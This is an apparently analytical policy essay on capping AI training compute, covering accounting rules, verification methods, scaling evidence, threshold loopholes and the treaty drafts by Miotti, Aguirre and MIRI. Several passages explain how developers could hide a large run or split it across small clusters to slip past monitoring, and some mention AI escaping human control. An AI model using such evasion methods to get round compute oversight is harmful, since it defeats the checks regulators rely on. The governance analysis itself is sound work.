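Suppose a developer spends 4 × 10^26 FLOP on pre-training, 2 × 10^26 on later training and 1 × 10^26 on generating private synthetic data. Training the teacher model that generated the data took another 5 × 10^26, and training a reward model took 0.5 × 10^26. The total is 4 × 10^26 FLOP if only pre-training counts, 7 × 10^26 under the Commission's rules and 12.5 × 10^26 under Aguirre's. If a legislature combined Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP with the Commission's accounting rules, it would allow this project, which Aguirre's proposal would forbid.

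### Estimating compute before a run

The 90-day run in the earlier example takes 216 million chip-hours. At the rental price of $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assume, it costs about $390 million. Before spending that much, a developer decides how large the model will be, how much data to train it on and how long the chips will run. Those decisions provide all the inputs for either formula.

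The Commission tells developers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. If they expect to cross the EU's threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing it and give the figure to two significant digits. Erben and colleagues think developers can be reasonably certain one to three weeks before final pre-training. They suggest a first notice when the company settles its allocation of chips, typically three to four weeks before final pre-training, but say a notice this early has limited value for assessing risk. That is less of a drawback for a ban, because the inspector needs only the number, but a month leaves little time to check it and go to court.

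Developers can't predict the compute for later training nearly as well. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pre-training as part of the same lifecycle, and expects the developer to keep counting compute. Under a cap, a company that pre-trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP might reach the limit a year later through routine updates, and would then have to stop improving a product already in use.

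Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model is generally presumed to have made a significant change if the work takes more than a third of the original compute. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, points out that this test is hard to apply when the original figure is unknown. It also reports that institutions have materially changed a model's abilities with quite small sets of fine-tuning data. Aguirre would add the new compute to the old, so anyone who modified a free model would need its developer's record of the compute used.

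### What an outside checker can use

In the simplest check, an inspector compares two compute estimates on paper, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware. Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. But most of the documents behind the two estimates come from the developer, who could alter them to match.

Cloud companies hold independent evidence of training compute, because they already record which chips a customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such records as usable now. Software can also tell AI training from other work by its power and network use. It did so with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises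 the work. Billing records are also incomplete, because a customer can split a run between providers, and a company that trains in its own data centre has no cloud billing records.

Electricity use is harder to hide. A cluster of 100,000 chips would draw more than 100 megawatts once servers and cooling are included, while BLOOM, a language model from 2022, averaged about 150 kilowatts during training. The grid operator would know about a load that size, and infrared cameras can pick up the heat from an undeclared site. An inspector can estimate a rough upper limit on the computation from power use, but can't tell training from climate simulation by power use alone. Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise false alarms.

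Hardware attestation would let inspectors get evidence from the chip itself, which uses a secret key to sign a report that they can verify remotely. This method can already confirm that an Nvidia H100 is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not how many operations it has performed over three months. The H100 does have counters for operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and someone who controls the firmware could tamper with them. One proposal would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip to enforce a usage allowance, using less than 1 per cent of its transistors, but there is no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread, so a programme that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034.

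Another method is proof of training, in which the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, together with the data used in between, and the inspector reruns a few randomly chosen stretches to see whether the results match. Ansari also puts this among the least mature methods. He found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on figures reported by the companies and had no independent technical means of verifying them. The Commission can demand information and impose fines, but Erben and colleagues doubt that the AI Act clearly gives it access to cloud companies' records.

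### How cheap checking is

Compute rules are cheap to verify when the developer is honest. The company already tracks its chips because they cost so much, and a few engineers can produce both estimates. Its main expense is legal advice on what to include, and clearer accounting rules would reduce this expense.

A careless developer needs an auditor because its engineers might use the wrong peak speed for their chips or forget to count synthetic data that another team generated. An auditor with access to the cluster's logs could find most of these mistakes for a tiny fraction of the cost of the run. The timing of the audit matters more than its cost, because the developer can still change its plans if an error is found before training, but afterwards the forbidden model already exists.

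Concealment is much harder to detect. A company with a million H100-class chips at 40 per cent utilisation would need only 29 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. It could record the work as service to customers or as failed experiments, and the power bill would look much the same. An inspector would have to account for how the whole fleet was used, month by month. Employees are probably the best safeguard, since a run of that size involves many people. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, though no one knows how often whistleblowing would expose a concealed run.

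A rival state could withhold logs and billing records and block access to whistleblowers. Aguirre proposes building controls into the chips, which only a handful of companies make. Any cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about a thousand H100s, would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. Such a cluster would take about 79 years to reach 10^27 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, so the rule leaves a wide margin against developers who try to combine small clusters. But it depends on chips that mostly don't exist yet, and Ansari warns that chip-making is becoming less concentrated, which would make it harder for governments to impose them. He thinks treaty hardware only needs to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does. Until governments have at least that, a country that signed a compute cap with a rival could find the rival's largest data centres and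 estimate their capacity, but would have to rely on the rival's own account of what ran inside them.

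## How closely training compute tracks dangerous ability

Compute rules assume that models trained with more compute are more capable and that more capable models are more dangerous. If either assumption is weak, a regulator could measure compute accurately and still set the threshold in the wrong place. Heim and Koessler split the first assumption in two, so that compute predicts how well a model performs its training task, that performance predicts useful abilities, and those abilities predict risk. Because all three correlations are imperfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

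### From compute to capability

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next fragment of text, falls smoothly as the developer adds compute, data and weights. A DeepMind team refined these scaling laws in 2022. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) applies the DeepMind curve with loss roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Ten times the compute therefore cuts loss by about 29 per cent, and a hundred times halves it.

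Legislators worry about abilities, though, and loss is only an imperfect guide to those. Heim and Koessler note that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although further scaling reversed this on several of them. Abilities can also jump, or seem to jump, while loss declines gradually. They can seem to jump because a test that gives credit only for a complete, correct answer shows no progress until the model gets every step right. So a developer can forecast a planned model's loss fairly well but cannot yet reliably forecast what it will be able to do.

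Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, rise with training compute. Epoch AI analysed results on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. Above 10^24 FLOP, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute.

Individual models can fall far from that trend. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and its June 2023 version scored 33 per cent. DeepSeek-V2, released eleven months later, took about 10^24 and scored 42 per cent. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, GPT-4 should have scored about 16 points higher with its roughly 20 times more compute, but it scored nine points lower. That 25-point gap is equivalent to about a hundredfold difference in compute. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, and GPT-4's true compute could be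 less than half the estimate, but these uncertainties would explain only a small part of the gap. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, finds that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 also outperform older ones trained with the same compute. He warns that the trend omits many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies has good estimates of their compute.

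Compute predicts scores much better within one family of models. Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights scored 25, 45 and 51 per cent on the same questions. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, uses the Llama 3 family as a natural experiment, since Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months and probably changed its methods little. Extrapolating from them, he finds that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did about as well as its pre-training compute, ten times GPT-4's, would suggest. This is one person's rough estimate, but it fits the Epoch figures. When the developer and methods stay the same, more compute produces a better model, but a statute has to apply the same number to every developer for years.

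### GPT-5 and the shift to later training

OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it was probably also the first new generation of GPT to use less training compute than the model before it.

Until about September 2024, most developers of language models used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. Then researchers found ways to scale up the later training of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a developer who would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training can get the same result with $20 million of pre-training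 and the same $2 million of later training. OpenAI probably couldn't yet apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale and was under pressure from competitors, so it used them on a smaller model.

Epoch's figure is an outside estimate and counts only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on all research computing, including experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. A cap on training runs would not cover most of that compute. Epoch also expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to scale the new methods.

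The pattern in 2025 extended beyond one company. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs were growing about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold over the same period, but the models they produced weren't necessarily the best. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, at roughly the time developers turned to reasoning models.

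Each earlier version of GPT used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a GPT-5 on that trend would have used 10^27 FLOP in pre-training, which is also the cap that Aguirre proposes. A legislator relying on the trend in 2023 would have expected that cap to stop GPT-5, but OpenAI would still have released the same model.

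### How fast a fixed line loses its meaning

Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor g every year. A model that took C FLOP can then be matched after t years with

C ÷ g^t.

The table applies this to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The costs use Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP and ignore the falling price of chips.

| Yearly gain (g) | Whose estimate | Compute to match the model in 2026 | Cost of that compute | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
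|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and others, 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $8 million | 25 months |
| 6 | Epoch AI, 2025 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2 million | 15 months |
| 16 | MIRI, 2025, low end | 3.9 × 10^23 | $270,000 | 10 months |
| 60 | MIRI, 2025, high end | 2.8 × 10^22 | $20,000 | 7 months |

If a legislature had set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2024 because it feared what a model trained with that much compute could do, a developer could build an equally able model in 2026 with about a ninth of the compute, even on the slowest estimate. That amount would be just above the 10^25 line in the House bill, and on the other estimates the amount needed would be below it.

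The estimates differ because they measure different things. A team led by Anson Ho based the threefold figure on models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, so the figure excludes gains from reasoning methods.

The sixfold figure comes from a later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100 per cent. The paper combines about 40 benchmarks covering about 200 models, giving each model one number for capability and each benchmark one for difficulty, much as chess ratings allow comparisons between players who have never met. It then estimates statistically how much of the progress at the frontier came from extra training compute, and attributes the rest to better software. The method assumes that one number can describe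 a model's ability, and Epoch acknowledges that developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks without improving it overall.

The highest range comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a trend line to the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and includes the gains from later training. This measures how quickly the developers using the least compute catch up, whereas Epoch's analysis uses the most capable models, whose developers may not have been trying to save compute.

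Catching up is what matters for a fixed threshold, because a developer who can match a forbidden model with less compute than the threshold has evaded it. MIRI's approach therefore measures something more relevant, but its estimate is more vulnerable to benchmark tuning, because the most efficient-looking models will include some that do better on tests than in real use. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, agreed in a discussion of MIRI's post that a factor of three is too low for catching up. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Epoch also suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms. An inspector could not detect better data by counting operations.

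Open models, whose weights anyone can download, also suggest that the link between training compute and ability weakens quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that abilities that appear at the frontier are likely to be widely available within a year, in models that run on a personal computer.

All these rates come from a period without a cap, when smaller developers learned partly from the outputs of larger models and large companies ran huge numbers of experiments. A worldwide cap would still allow the experiments, but it would remove the largest models that smaller developers learn from, so catching up would probably slow somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much.

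### Four gaps below the line

Pistillo and Villalobos identify four techniques that allow a model to stay below a compute threshold while being more capable than its training compute would suggest. They call these techniques loopholes, but they are gaps in what a training threshold covers, since most developers who use them are trying to save money and would do so without any law.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether this compute counted, and SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have counted it only if the starting model was already above the threshold. The EU counts fine-tuning compute. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting it once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. On the DeepMind curve, 14.4 per cent more compute lowers loss by 2 per cent, which they take as the smallest reliably detectable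 improvement. They would ignore smaller amounts because regulators could not keep track of them all; Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone.

The 15 per cent cut-off now looks too high. In Epoch's illustration, the later training uses only 10 per cent as much compute as the pre-training but has the same effect as a tenfold increase in pre-training. The proposed rule would not count any of the later training.

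Model reuse covers distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained models demonstrate a task to a new one, which may surpass them. One kickstarted model needed 9.6 times fewer steps to match a model trained from scratch. In reincarnation, a developer uses an earlier system to speed up the training of its successor. This cuts compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim is to match the old system, and 2 to 5 when the aim is to beat it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse cuts compute by up to ten times and suggest a threshold ten times lower for reused models, which would be 10^25 FLOP in America and 10^24 in Europe.

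Their tenfold figure is rough. Part of the evidence is that distilled models can be a tenth of the size of their teachers, but a smaller model isn't necessarily as good as its teacher. In the one comparison they plot at equal performance, distillation saved 60 per cent, or a factor of 2.5. They also describe a developer who trains a model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a smaller model distilled from it. That would get round a law that applied only to released models. A ban on training would forbid the larger model too, but inspectors would have to find it to enforce the ban.

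Model expansion means adding new, untrained weights to a trained model and continuing the training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Published experiments report compute savings of 20 to 76 per cent. At the top of that range, a developer can do with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP what would otherwise take 10^26, which is a smaller gain than a year of efficiency improvements brings on most estimates.

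The fourth gap is that extra computation when a model is used can improve its performance without adding to the training total. A developer can have the model produce many answers and keep the best, or reason for longer before it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP on a request, but at 10^14 it might perform like a model trained with 10^26. The benefit usually levels off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where even more compute per request can replace a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase in training compute.

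Such heavy use is expensive, so a company with millions of customers will limit it, but someone who needs only one success, such as a working cyberattack, might pay for it. Pistillo and Villalobos would add the equivalent training compute to the model's total. However, the developer can't know in advance how much a customer will spend, and under a ban the same weights would be legal for one customer and illegal for another. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU's threshold, the revoked US threshold and Britain's emerging code of practice all ignore the compute used to run a model. He also counts the software around a model, such as tools and long-term memory, as a separate source of ability that no training total includes.

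Multiplying these savings together, or by the yearly gains in the table, would count some gains twice, because MIRI's estimate already includes later training and benchmark scores already reflect some of the extra computation that reasoning models use.

### From capability to danger

Even if compute predicted a model's ability perfectly, the danger would also depend on other factors. Heim and Koessler list several, including whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to cause harm and have the means, and how well institutions cope. A model that finds security flaws helps criminals, but it also helps the company that wants to fix them first. More able models are also more accurate and in some respects harder to trick, which makes certain failures rarer, but people rely on them more heavily, so their failures do more harm. Heim and Koessler say there is no evidence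 to tell which effect dominates.

General ability also predicts some particular abilities better than others. Epoch AI compared its Capabilities Index with the benchmarks that go into it and found a median correlation of 0.90, but the lowest was 0.46. An overall score could therefore badly mislead a regulator worried about one skill, and compute predicts even the overall score imperfectly.

Training compute is an even weaker guide to dangerous ability in specialised models. Heim and Koessler note that biological design tools, such as programs that predict protein shapes, generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. Data quality matters more for these tools, and researchers know little about how they scale. A compute cap low enough to cover them would also cover a very large number of ordinary projects.

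Autonomy is the main difficulty for a law meant to keep AI to controllable tools, because training compute is some guide to capability and perhaps to generality, but hardly any guide to autonomy. An oracle and an agent that runs a company could have been trained with the same amount of compute. A compute cap can prevent Aguirre's triple combination only by limiting capability, so it would forbid a very large oracle, which Aguirre's definition of tool AI allows, and permit a smaller model that somebody has turned into an agent.

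Low training compute is better evidence that a model is safe than high training compute is that a model is dangerous. There is no reason to fear that a spam filter trained with 10^18 FLOP will escape human control. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP is much weaker evidence that it will escape, and inspectors would need to know much more about the model.

### The case against fixed thresholds

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is the computer scientist Sara Hooker, whose 2024 paper on their limitations questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk. According to Ansari, Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes over time and that more compute doesn't always bring more risk. She also objects that thresholds leave out improvements made after training or during use. These problems are worst for a threshold fixed in statute, which stays the same while methods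 change and could soon be obsolete.

Dean Ball, a policy writer, also argues in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024) that a threshold gives AI companies one more reason to reduce their use of compute, a cost they already want to cut. Banks, by contrast, still want to grow, even though American law regulates large banks more strictly than small ones and this distorts their behaviour. Start-ups and universities economise on compute because they have little money, Chinese companies because of export controls, and the largest developers because small percentages of their bills are worth millions.

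Ball's main example is a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth as many weights. The figure is only suggestive, because OpenAI never published GPT-4's size and the number of weights is not the same as training compute. But later estimates of algorithmic efficiency have supported his general point.

He thinks governments have two poor choices. They can keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, but then smaller companies will soon build models with the same abilities without any oversight. Or they can leave it where it is, and the law will gradually cover much of the industry as computing gets cheaper. He would stop using compute thresholds to trigger regulation of models and keep them, at most, for reporting.

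### The replies to Hooker and Ball

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands the purpose of thresholds, because they propose using compute only as a first filter before evaluations. They would allow precautions based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if the model proves harmless.

They also distinguish evasion from gradual progress in methods. They think evasion is hard because cutting compute makes a model worse. Progress in methods weakens the threshold over time, but they expected it to happen slowly enough for regulators to adjust. Ball could accept this distinction and still say that the threshold speeds up the search for better methods.

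Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, also from 2024, defends the thresholds on practical grounds. If regulators had no cheap way to choose which models to examine, every start-up would have to pay for dangerous-capability tests, most of them pointless. New dangers will probably show up first in the largest training runs, so regulators can test those and raise the threshold if they find nothing. Transformer too says that compute alone should not decide whether a company may release a model.

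### What remains of the replies under a ban

Supporters of a compute ban can't defend it by saying that compute is only a first filter, because a ban doesn't let a harmless developer take a few tests and carry on. Heim and Koessler say that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and final the requirement should be, and a ban is about as burdensome and final as a requirement can be.

They do add that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, and that a threshold affecting only a handful of rich companies can serve as more than a filter. Aguirre's 10^27 fits that advice better than the House bill's 10^25. But raising the threshold to spare harmless models also gives developers more room to build dangerous ones below it, and that room grows every year as methods improve.

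Transformer's idea of testing models and raising the threshold if nothing goes wrong also fails under a ban, because nobody could train models above it to test. Legislators would have to rely on evidence from smaller models and guesses about larger ones when deciding whether to move the threshold.

The largest training runs no longer reliably show new abilities first, though no leading model has come from a tiny run. In 2024 Transformer could report that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, but GPT-5 and the other leading models of 2025 broke that pattern. If most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 6 × 10^25, then a filter set at 10^25 would catch many of them. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed nearly all of them, and a cap of 10^27 would have forbidden none.

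The argument about small companies holds up well, as long as the legislature keeps the cap far above what they can afford.

Heim and Koessler's point that less compute means a worse model also holds, and it is the best argument for a compute ban, because it means that a cap would slow the most advanced developers. They report that the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, this makes those runs 24 times more effective each year. A binding cap would stop the growth in compute but leave the efficiency gain, so progress, measured on a logarithmic scale as in scaling laws, would continue at a little over half its former speed. With a threefold efficiency gain, it would continue at 44 per cent of its former speed, and with a sixteenfold gain, at two-thirds. The slowdown would be smaller if the best models kept growing more slowly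 than the largest ones, as they did between 2023 and 2025.

A fixed compute ban therefore delays dangerous abilities. Suppose that an ability would take 10^28 FLOP to produce when a fixed cap of 10^27 came into force. A developer could produce it legally after about 15 months at Epoch's rate of improvement, about two years at the slower historical rate, or seven to ten months at MIRI's rates.

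## Bans written as compute limits

Several people have drafted compute caps. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a short model treaty that Miotti wrote while working at Conjecture, an AI company. Aguirre proposed his caps in 2025. Later that year, four MIRI researchers drafted fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

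| | Miotti | Aguirre | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Developing, possessing or using a system above 10^24 FLOP | Any model output with more than 10^27 FLOP behind it, or any system running faster than 10^20 FLOP/s | Training above 10^24 FLOP, or further training of older models above 10^23 |
| Required below the ban | Proof of safeguards from 10^21 FLOP | Reporting from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP |
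| Who may move the line | A future international agency, with yearly reviews by member states | A future international agency, in discussion with member states | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |

### Miotti's moratorium

States that joined Miotti's treaty would "prohibit the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. The treaty has no exemption for existing models, so any state that joined would have had to shut down GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and was well above that limit.

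A company accused of exceeding the limit could dispute two of Miotti's definitions. He defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that hardly any of the operations in a very large training run count as FLOP. He also defines compute to include the resources used to run a model, which leaves it unclear whether years of answering customers' questions would count towards the total. A few extra sentences could fix both definitions.

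Miotti concedes that his thresholds are "imperfect proxies" and that dangerous systems will need less compute as methods improve. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, also accept that a compute threshold "may become unviable" for this reason. Under the treaty, a conference in Geneva would review the limit at least once a year, and eventually an agency would adjust it. The agency could lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. But states would only promise to negotiate the agency's creation, and the treaty has no voting rule for the conference.

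Miotti also proposes banning human-level AI and superintelligence with no compute threshold. That ban would cover a dangerous model trained with only 10^23 FLOP, but someone would first have to decide that the model had reached human level.

### Aguirre's two caps

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes "a hard limit on the total compute going into any AI model output", starting at 10^27 FLOP. The limit counts the computation used to produce an answer as well as the computation used in training. A company that trained a model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP could use at most 4 × 10^26 FLOP to produce a single answer. Few users would notice this limit, since even the heavy use that Pistillo and Villalobos describe takes about 10^14 FLOP per request.

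The speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s matters more for models in use. It is roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips, and a system running at that speed would take 116 days to perform 10^27 operations. The limit applies to a whole system of connected networks, so a developer couldn't get around the training cap by linking many legal models and running them together at unlimited speed.

The speed limit needs tighter wording, though. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre approximates a model's speed by the speed of the whole cluster it runs on. By that measure, a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s would break the limit even if it only helped schoolchildren with homework, each in a separate conversation. If the limit applied to each conversation separately, the homework service would be legal, but an inspector would have to work out which copies of the model were cooperating.

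Above either cap, training and use are "prohibited pending international agreed lift of compute cap". In Aguirre's example of how to reach this prohibition, the American government would first ask companies to stop runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, and could lift this pause if other countries refused to take similar steps. An international agency would later agree binding limits with its member states. It could lower them to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety.

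Aguirre concedes that faster chips would bring smaller and smaller clusters under his rules. He also cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If the most capable systems became more efficient at that rate, he writes, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

### MIRI's ban and licence

MIRI's agreement prohibits "any training run exceeding the Strict Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and requires a licence for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. For example, a university might want to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $350,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. Its government must first send the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute to the agreement's technical body. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre must both approve the run in writing. The technical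 body can request copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

The agreement treats existing models separately. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many are free to download, so nobody could stop people from using them. The agreement instead limits post-training of these models to 10^23 FLOP, but it loosely defines post-training as any training run after a model's pre-training. Read literally, the limit would also apply to a new model that used 5 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning, even though its total is below the main cap. The commentary shows that the drafters meant the limit to cover only existing models.

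Inspectors would count either the operations actually performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Each 8-bit operation would therefore count as a full operation, and each 32-bit operation would count as more than one.

The agreement also defines superintelligence, as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Courts could not safely wait for proof of that, so anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation shall "be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A prosecutor would only have to prove the unauthorised breach. But a weather forecaster who carelessly ran slightly over the limit would be in the same legal position as someone trying to build a superintelligence.

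The technical body can exempt activities it considers safe, such as training for self-driving cars or medical technology, and some exempt runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP. Exemptions would spare a weather forecaster who asked in advance, but they would also give officials the power to grant something very valuable.

The head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it, so either government could let an emergency tightening expire by withholding approval.

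Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but use compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They also admit that the plan depends on powerful AI continuing to need a great deal of training compute, and that reasoning models may be an early sign that this is changing. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* kept the same thresholds.

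### Why the caps are a thousandfold apart

Aguirre's cap is meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence while keeping today's general-purpose models legal, so he set it above the compute used to train them. He explains in a footnote that 10^27 FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a system when he wrote, and that a larger or smaller number might make sense once people better understand how capability grows with compute. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold in much the same way.

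MIRI wants to stop development sooner, before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, because such a system could find ways to train its successors with less compute. Governments can raise a cap that turns out to be too low, but if it is too high, somebody may train a dangerous model. That is hard to reverse, as Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window*, because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and no country can prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

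In a post about its thresholds, MIRI says that "nobody knows" how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws don't give the amount, because they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

That is a good argument for a low cap, but it doesn't determine how low, since it would support 10^23 FLOP just as well. To choose a number, MIRI looked at existing models that it believes are not yet dangerous. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and both were near the frontier in 2025. MIRI set the cap a little below those figures, partly because it expected one or two years to pass before an agreement took effect.

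Most of that margin disappears during the wait. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a 2025 run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 9 × 10^24 FLOP after two. By the second year, a legal run could produce a better model than either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. At Epoch's sixfold rate, this would happen within the first year. MIRI calls its choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the methods available when the agreement begins, will not be enough for superintelligence.

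The low cap also affects many more people. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000 and 10^27 costs about $700 million. A well-funded university department could exceed MIRI's 10^24 cap, unlike Aguirre's 10^27 cap, which only a handful of companies could exceed, so the argument that compute rules don't affect small organisations is much weaker at 10^24.

Timing explains part of the gap between the caps. Suppose Aguirre's agency lowered his cap each year to keep the forbidden level of ability the same. The cap would reach MIRI's 10^24 in just under four years with sixfold yearly efficiency gains, a little over six years with threefold gains, and seven and a half years with the 2.5-fold gains that Aguirre cites. Other drafters have chosen numbers across the same range. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists one proposal with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP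 and a later text by Miotti and others with 10^27, a thousand times the figure in Miotti's 2023 treaty.

### Finding a small cluster

A cap of 10^24 FLOP is much harder to enforce than one of 10^27, because a developer can reach it with far fewer chips. MIRI's agreement therefore also forbids keeping a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

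Scher and colleagues assume that someone trains on 16 chips with 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and achieves half the peak speed. The cluster then performs

16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

A cluster of this size would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week and the cap of 10^24 FLOP in about two years. MIRI thinks a run that long might be detected, but admits that such clusters probably can't be monitored reliably.

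A larger illegal cluster of 100 chips would finish the run in less than four months, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters with fewer chips to be quite difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach MIRI's cap in just over a day, but would need more than three years to reach Aguirre's. Satellites alone might therefore be enough to enforce a cap of 10^27 against secret projects for some years. Enforcing MIRI's cap would depend on sales records, informants and inspections.

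A developer could also spread a training run over many small clusters connected by the internet. Twenty clusters of 16 chips could finish in five or six weeks if distance did not slow them down. MIRI's rules would treat them as one cluster because they work together, but an inspector would have to discover the connection. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise it.

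### Why MIRI restricts research

Better algorithms would make this problem worse every year. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, the largest safe unmonitored cluster would shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and a fifth of one chip after four. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so after four years inspectors would need to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and are certain that it is undesirable.

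The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by an estimated factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. Another invention of that size could undermine a compute cap with little warning.

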